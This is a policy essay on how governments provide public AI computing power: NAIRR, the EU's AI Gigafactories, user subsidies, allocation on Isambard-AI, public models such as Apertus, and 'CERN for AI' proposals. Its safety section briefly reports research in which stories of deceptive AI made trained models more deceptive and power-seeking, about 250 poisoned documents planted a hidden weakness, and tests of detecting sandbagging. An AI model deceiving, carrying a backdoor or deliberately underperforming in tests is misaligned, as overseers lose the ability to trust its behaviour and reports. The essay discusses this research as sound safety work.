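The institutes argued that in the short to medium term, only the large technology companies could provide computing on the scale proposed, so the government would end up licensing it from them. The companies would supply both the chips and the tools, which shape how researchers work. Public money would therefore expand private infrastructure and deepen universities' dependence on it, making the companies harder to regulate. As evidence, the institutes quoted Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that a government supercomputer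 centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete.

AI Now Institute and Data & Society also objected to the plan's view of research, noting that lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done important work on AI without large computers. They proposed spending the money on scholarships, fellowships for social scientists in federal agencies, and public consultation. They wanted to pause the plan until the government had settled how to protect the privacy of people in its datasets. They also thought talk of a race with China served the companies' interests.

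In The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, the Stanford group replied that power was already concentrated, that doing nothing would concentrate it further, and that wider access would let outsiders audit the companies' systems. Ho and colleagues added in their blueprint that public ownership would not remove the companies either, because a government would buy its hardware from another concentrated industry and probably hire a large technology company to build the system.

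The NAIRR Task Force addressed the worry by proposing a mix of university, federal and commercial machines, with agencies choosing suppliers in a new competition every two years. It also asked for a standard software environment across all of them, so that researchers could move a project between machines without rewriting it. The Task Force noted that companies had developed the two leading AI software frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, but had released them for anyone to use.

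The prediction about supply proved too pessimistic. Summit, a government machine, provided most of the pilot's initial computing speed, and Britain went on to build Isambard-AI. Open software has also made changing suppliers easier than the critics feared. But the Stanford plan would have started with rented cloud computing, the arrangement the critics described, and a temporary rental can become permanent if the government never funds a public machine. A government can limit that risk by owning enough capacity for its steady workload and renting only for peaks, from more than one supplier.

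The critics' question about what else the money could fund is harder to answer. Cheaper GPU time doesn't help a legal scholar who needs a salary. Some audits of large models need substantial computing, so spending on computing and spending on salaries can complement each other, but a government with a fixed budget still has to choose between them.

### Promising to buy time from a private site

The European Union began with AI Factories, which offer start-ups and small firms access to supercomputers and free technical help. By July 2026 it had 19. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed something much larger. According to the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), even the most advanced Factories could develop mainly mid-sized models, and the next generation would need at least three to four times as many chips.

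The regulation, adopted in January 2026, let public authorities support an AI Gigafactory either by paying for part of the equipment, which they would then own for at least five years, or by promising to buy computing time of the same value. The call for tenders uses the second option, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure.

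On 30 July, EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactory sites (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Bids are due by 12 November. EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to open within 18 months.

The EU may commit up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match whatever it commits. The private consortium finds the rest and pays the running costs. If the equipment cost €4 billion, the most the EU could commit would be

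0.17 × €4 billion = €680 million.

If member states contributed the same amount, public purchases would equal 34% of the equipment cost. The consortium would still have to raise the construction money first, because the authorities pay for computing time only once the machine is working.

Seven such sites would require €4.76 billion from the EU at the maximum rate. The EU has so far committed €1 billion, an average of about €143 million a site, or less than 4% of the equipment cost in this example. A further €4 billion would raise the average to about €714 million, enough to reach the maximum rate, but that money depends on the next long-term EU budget.

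*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. If the EU's €143 million bought a proportional share of a €4 billion machine with that many chips, the EU could use about 3,600 of them, fewer than Isambard-AI has. Member states' purchases would at least double the public share. The EU's share would be free for public bodies, EU-funded research and innovation by small firms, and the consortium would sell most of the remaining capacity.

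Officials argue that a guaranteed customer makes these sites easier to finance. EuroHPC JU expects the public commitments to attract more than €20 billion of private investment and make large-scale computing cheaper and easier to obtain in Europe. The arrangement also protects taxpayers from construction risk, since they don't pay for time at a site that never opens. In exchange, they give up ownership, and they could overpay if the contract fixes a price for five years while better chips make computing cheaper.

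Open Future's main objection is that the tender documents allow hyperscalers (global cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) to act as "anchor customers", whose large early orders make a site viable. The services they run there may be exempt from the site's general sovereignty conditions. A scheme meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies could therefore need their business to survive. The Commission's research on the data-centre market found that operators often lease new capacity to the same three companies because it brings a faster return.

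The rules contain some protection. A legal entity under EU control must represent each consortium, contracts guarantee the public share of computing time, and bidders that rely on a few large customers must show how they will attract European customers by a set date. A hyperscaler could not simply take the hours reserved for researchers. But it could threaten to leave, and an operator that depended on its rent would have to take the threat seriously.

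It is uncertain whether enough European customers will appear. Bidders have to show evidence of demand, but they may use letters of intent, which are usually not binding. Open Future also argues that building so far ahead of demand will push European AI towards methods that need enormous machines, whether or not those methods suit European companies and researchers. Signed contracts with European users would be better evidence of demand than the number of bidders.

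### Subsidising users

Governments can also pay part or all of a researcher's computing bill. The government sets the eligibility rules, the user usually picks the supplier, and the supplier sets the price. NSF's CloudBank, which Ho and colleagues describe, lets researchers with certain federal grants spend money on any of several commercial clouds through one portal. CloudBank also negotiates bulk discounts and trains people to use the services.

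A subsidy needs no construction and can end quickly if it doesn't work. It works poorly when GPUs are scarce, because extra money can raise prices instead of supply. Ho and colleagues also suggested that some researchers leave cloud credits unused because the platforms are difficult to use. If the subsidy covers only part of the bill, it favours people who can pay the rest.

Canada combines this approach with two others. Its C$2 billion strategy, announced in December 2024, set aside up to C$1 billion for public machines, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. The main dispute is over how Canadian the private part will be. An early award of up to C$240 million went to the Canadian AI company Cohere, which planned to use a data centre run by CoreWeave, an American firm. Canada has its own evidence for public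 machines. In 2016 its national academic computing body, Compute Canada, calculated that commercial clouds would cost 4 to 10 times as much as running its own machines.

India relies more on private suppliers. Companies offer GPUs through a government portal, and the state pays part of the price. In late 2025 the portal had about 38,000 GPUs at around 65 rupees (less than one US dollar) an hour. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of the wider IndiaAI Mission at about 10,000 crore rupees, or $1.14 billion. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, doubt that cheap access will bring the independence India wants, because the country still depends on foreign chips and has few specialists in advanced AI.

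China has subsidised both the supply and use of computing power. The central government has promoted data-centre hubs in the country's west and networks to share their capacity, while cities have given companies vouchers for computing time. In 2025 Chinese media reported that as much as 80% of newly built capacity was idle. That figure is hard to check, but a plausible explanation for the idle capacity is that local governments and investors rushed to build centres before they had customers, often far from the companies that might have used them. Vouchers can bring some of that capacity into use, but they can't fix a data centre's poor location or unsuitable chips.

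### Dependence on chips and remote services

None of the four designs frees a country from foreign suppliers. A country can own the building, the machine and the data and still be unable to replace the processors. Stan notes that the chips in Europe's Gigafactories will still come from America. Singh and Sengupta point out that American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

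Some kinds of dependence are riskier than others. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

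That order covered models rather than rented GPUs, but any service delivered from abroad can be cut off in the same way. Chips in a domestic data centre normally keep working after their maker stops selling new ones, so a government that owns them has time, perhaps several years, to find another supplier. A Gigafactory contract offers less security, because the public authorities own none of the machine and depend on the operator to keep it running.

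Buying from several chip makers reduces the risk further, and AIRR already uses Nvidia and Intel chips. This takes extra engineering work, since software tuned for one company's chips often runs slowly on another's until someone adapts it.

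## Deciding what the computing time is for

However a government obtains its chips, someone has to choose whose jobs run on them. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. A programme can split the hours into many small awards or a few large ones, or reserve them for subjects that ministers consider important.

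### Small awards, large awards and national priorities

Isambard-AI's 48 million GPU-hours a year would cover 4,800 awards of 10,000 hours or 48 awards of a million. AIRR makes both small and large awards. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, runs a "Gateway" route for newcomers. The limit is 10,000 hours over three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, which is enough to run four to five GPUs non-stop. A larger route, described in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers 50,000 to 1.4 million hours over six or twelve months. Start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI unit can receive up to 1 million hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. An award of that size would use about 2% of the machine's yearly supply, equivalent to running 114 GPUs non-stop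 for a year.

Actual needs vary even more. A Manchester team adapted a weather model to predict British air pollution using eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU-hours. UK-LLM, a University College London project that trains language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages, has used more than half a million GPU-hours, which small awards could not have provided.

Most academic AI research needs far less. Gil and Jha write in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (2024) that AI researchers avoid national machines because applications ask for expected results, and exploratory work often changes direction after the first experiments. Conference deadlines also make a slow queue risky. NAIRR responded with a "start-up" award, which requires only a short description and takes at most two weeks to decide, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting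 Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

British policy leans the other way. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised "Big bets over small wins" and complained that earlier schemes had put keeping machines busy ahead of results. But large allocations use up a machine's time quickly. When the government announced AIRR time for six start-ups, it was also talking to about 30 other firms. If all 36 received the maximum, they would use three-quarters of Isambard-AI's yearly supply. Many will probably get less, or use the Cambridge machine, but if the government published a cap on the unit's total, universities would know how much remains for them.

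Large awards also need closer checking. One of the six start-ups, Prima Mente, received a million hours, and the University of Bristol describes its new model as having 100 billion parameters and training on 80 trillion tokens (small pieces of data). A common rule of thumb gives the computing required:

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations.

A million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, at 40% of top speed, supply about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/34 of that. The figures could both be right if the model uses only a few of its parameters for each token, or if it was trained on only part of the data. If a programme published the hours used alongside the results, outsiders could check these explanations.

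UKRI chooses proposals in an unusual way. Each applicant reviews up to five other applicants' proposals, drawn from a separate pool so that a harsh score can't improve the reviewer's own chances. UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier has priority, and a partial lottery can decide who in the middle tier receives the remaining hours. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose between proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank. If UKRI followed the winners and losers of the middle-tier draw, it could also measure what an allocation does for researchers who would otherwise have had none, which the XSEDE studies only approximated.

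The same call gives priority to fusion, materials, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. AI safety is not on the list. The call also lets the government pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

### What public compute does for AI safety

Supporters of public compute often argue that it advances AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, hard to misuse and subject to human control. Such research may bring a company little revenue, so it fits the general argument for public funding.

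In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including testing, interpretability and resistance to attack, and treated health, the environment and education as secondary. The first 35 projects were more mixed. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists language-model safety alongside permafrost mapping and the identification of farm pests. Two of the five projects highlighted in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* concern the security or inner workings of AI models, but NSF presumably chose the five as good examples, so they are weak evidence about the full set of projects.

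NSF has not published the share of NAIRR's computing time that went to safety. The nearest figure is older and covers funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* found that NSF's programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI received about $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million for AI research, or 2.5%.

Britain reserves computing time for its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing in AIRR and the exascale programme, and under the roadmap it decides how to use its allocation. DSIT has not published the size of that allocation or the total for safety projects. Safety researchers outside AISI have to compete in the general calls. One such call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (June 2025), named fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials and defence. A safety project could have applied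 under fundamental AI research, but would have had to compete with robotics projects.

Two safety projects show what researchers can do with public computing time. Geodesic Research, working with AISI, trained language models from scratch on data that included invented stories about AI. Stories of deceptive machines made the models more deceptive and power-seeking, and stories of well-behaved ones had the opposite effect, even when they were only 0.1% of the data. In the second project, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted malicious documents in training data. About 250 were enough to create a hidden weakness, almost regardless of the model's size. Researchers could not have run either experiment on a finished model, because both depended on controlling the training data. Geodesic's project is better evidence that public compute added something, because Anthropic has far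 more computing power of its own and the second project might have happened without Isambard-AI.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, also benefits, provided a company has released the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The weights of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B fill about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that keeps such models loaded. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that a researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, the software turns it into a list of measurements and changes to make inside the model, and the service runs it and returns the results. Many groups can share one copy of a model, so each needs only a small fraction of the hardware.

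More GPUs don't give researchers access to models that companies keep private. AISI can test some of these models before release because their developers have agreed to it. Gil and Jha point out that paid access through a company's interface limits what academics can study, since the model itself stays hidden. AISI has also tested ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. According to the programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*, current methods may be unreliable, and the more effective ones need deep access that outside testers often lack. A government that wants this research done has to obtain access through agreements or legislation.

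For the rest, there are cheaper options than a supercomputer. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has given safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs. Adjusted for the older chips' lower speed, the cluster has about 1.5% of Isambard-AI's computing capacity. AISI's Alignment Project gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the UK government announced up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits to go with them. At an assumed £3 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy about 1.7 million GPU-hours. Companies also give researchers credits, as OpenAI did through NAIRR, but safety researchers may then depend on the company whose product they are studying.

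These sums are too small to justify building a national machine for safety research alone, but they also show that reserving time on an existing machine would cost little. Setting aside 2% of Isambard-AI for safety researchers outside government would provide more computing than the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster.

### Whether it also speeds up capabilities

Some safety researchers have the opposite concern, that general-purpose compute will improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) urged researchers to judge a project by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities, because work meant to improve safety can also advance capabilities. Public programmes rarely apply such a test, and they openly fund some capabilities work. Sovereign AI's first recipients include Cosine, which builds a coding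 assistant, and Doubleword, which makes models cheaper to run.

The amounts of compute are small enough to be reassuring. A million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI is about 7% of CSET's estimate for training GPT-4 and 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Ideas are harder to contain, because a company can apply a published training method to a thousand times as many chips. The Isambard Summit's programme includes a talk by Bidipta Sarkar of Oxford on making evolution strategies, a training technique, run a hundred times faster on billion-parameter models. If a method like that proved useful at larger scale, its effect would depend little on the public share of the world's chips.

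How much an award of computing time adds depends on what the recipient would have done without it. A start-up with investors could often rent the same GPUs, so free hours mainly save it money, although they may let it move sooner. An academic without an allocation might run a smaller experiment or move to a company. Gil and Jha report that many AI professors already spend part of their week in industry to use its computers, often on work they cannot publish. Public compute that keeps some of them in universities could therefore slow the companies slightly. Safety researchers outside the large companies have fewer other sources of compute, so an hour granted to them probably adds more.

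This suggests that public compute has a small effect on the overall pace of AI and a potentially larger one on safety, as long as safety researchers receive some of it. The allocation rules matter more than the size of the machine. A programme could publish a minimum share for safety and ask applicants for large awards what they would do if refused. UKRI already asks whether a project would be impossible without AIRR. Extra review makes sense for large projects that aim to make general-purpose models stronger or cheaper to train, but checking every 10,000-hour award would take more effort than it was worth. Before Isambard-AI opened, PoliticsHome reported that AISI would help approve projects and be able to examine code on the machine, though the details were unsettled. Under UKRI's current call, UKRI and DSIT make the final decision.

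NAIRR's publication rule needs an exception. The pilot's first call required that all results be open and publishable, which is right for most science. But a team that discovers a working attack on widely used models should be able to warn the developers before publishing.

### Public models

Governments can also use the machines to build a model of their own. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called for a "public option" for AI, like public health insurance that competes with private plans. Companies could still sell their models, but they would face a competitor that is accountable to voters and sells no advertising. In *Public AI* (Marda, Sun and Surman, 2024), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued more broadly for public funding of open data, software and models from many organisations,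 including non-profits, so that no single state agency would control the result.

There were precedents. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, cites BigScience, a research collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer in 2022. The fullest test so far is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

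6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations,

about a third of GPT-4's training. The developers used up to 4,096 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's and estimated that a repeat would take about 90 days, including interruptions. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or 18% of Isambard-AI's year. A country with one good supercomputer can afford a model like this every year or two, at a noticeable cost to its other researchers.

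Apertus did very well on openness. Its developers released the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data, whereas most companies that call their models open release only the weights. The developers also excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when the owners opted out after the text had been collected. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

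Apertus performed respectably for its budget. On general tests of language and knowledge, the larger Apertus model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released more than a year earlier, but it was weaker at mathematics and coding. The compute gap has since widened, with GPT-6 Astra estimated to have used about 150 times as much compute as Apertus.

The telecoms company Swisscom offered Apertus to its business customers from the start, but nobody can count all the model's users because anyone can download it and run it privately. Download figures would not reliably show uptake, since many people try a model only once. A better measure would be how many public bodies and firms rely on Apertus for regular work even though companies offer free alternatives.

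Those alternatives are the main argument against public models. A government could host a stronger open model from a company and spend nothing on training. Schneier and Sanders's proposal partly addresses this objection, because a company can stop releasing its models or change the licence, and a country that has never trained one would have trouble replacing it. The case for public models is stronger in research, because experiments like Geodesic's require knowing exactly what a model was trained on, and Apertus gives scientists that information at a scale few universities could produce. A public model built with a small fraction of OpenAI's or Google's computing power is much less likely to succeed as a consumer product that puts competitive pressure on them.

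### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Countries could respond to that weakness by pooling their money, as European states did for particle physics at CERN. People now use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus popularised the comparison in the New York Times in July 2017. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read with understanding, because he thought university laboratories were too small for the problem and companies too interested in advertising. In 2018 a group of European researchers founded CLAIRE, which proposed a network of existing laboratories around a central hub with computing on the scale of Google's. Both plans were mainly about doing better science, and neither included a detailed budget.

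LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open AI datasets, launched a petition in March 2023 for a publicly funded facility with about 100,000 advanced AI chips to train open models and study their safety in public. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* values each of Isambard-AI's chips at about £25,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost about £2.5 billion.

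The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, drew up the most detailed plan in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). The proposed institution would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe, and close allies such as Britain and Canada could join. The think tank estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

The EU has compared its AI plans to CERN but has not closely copied CERN's structure. When Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the Gigafactories in February 2025, she compared them to CERN, although private consortia will run them. In November 2025 the Commission launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which coordinates funding, data, computing and training for scientists who use or develop AI. RAISE has no central laboratory and most closely resembles the network CLAIRE proposed.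 Its pilot budget is about 0.3% of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for.

### A shared laboratory for dangerous research

Other authors want an international laboratory because they consider advanced AI too dangerous to leave to competing companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility as the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a more modest "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of compute and access to companies' models, but only to study safety. Companies would continue to develop AI.

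MAGIC would rely mainly on its ban, rather than its laboratory, to end the race. Without the ban, the consortium would be one more competitor. Once governments had agreed to the ban, they would have achieved the hardest part of the agreement, and the laboratory would mainly serve to make the ban acceptable by offering members a share of the gains. The Safety Project needs no ban, but Ho, Barnhart and colleagues acknowledged that companies might refuse to share their models, and that the project could draw safety experts away from the companies where they are most needed.

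Supporters of secret and open research both use CERN's name for the institutions they propose, though the two designs are incompatible. CERN is a poor model for secrecy because its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, while MAGIC would have to guard its models against theft. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a compromise in which most research is open and the most sensitive work stays behind tighter security. LAION rejects the case for secrecy because it regards public scrutiny as the best protection.

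Governments had little to lose by sharing the discovery of the Higgs boson, because nobody can sell it. AI models, however, earn money and have military uses, which gives every member a reason to hold back its best people and ideas. To counter this, MAGIC would distribute the benefits among members, and the European blueprint would let companies commercialise some of the results. Those promises are more credible in a small group of allies than in a body that includes both the United States and China.

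MAGIC needs both countries, because either one could gain the lead by ignoring the ban. CERN began with twelve European states and could add others gradually, though it was not free of political disputes and ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine. A European laboratory could also start with whichever countries were willing, but it would have no power to stop dangerous work elsewhere.

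Delay may be the largest obstacle to an international AI laboratory. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. An AI laboratory that took 14 years would open with a design several chip generations old. The Centre for Future Generations wants to avoid this by copying the American defence research agency DARPA, where programme managers can start and stop projects quickly. The hardware can be built quickly, as Bristol took Isambard-AI from concept to operation in under two years, but one government paid for that machine and one university ran it. The members of an international laboratory would first need to agree on who pays, who hosts it and who may see the results.
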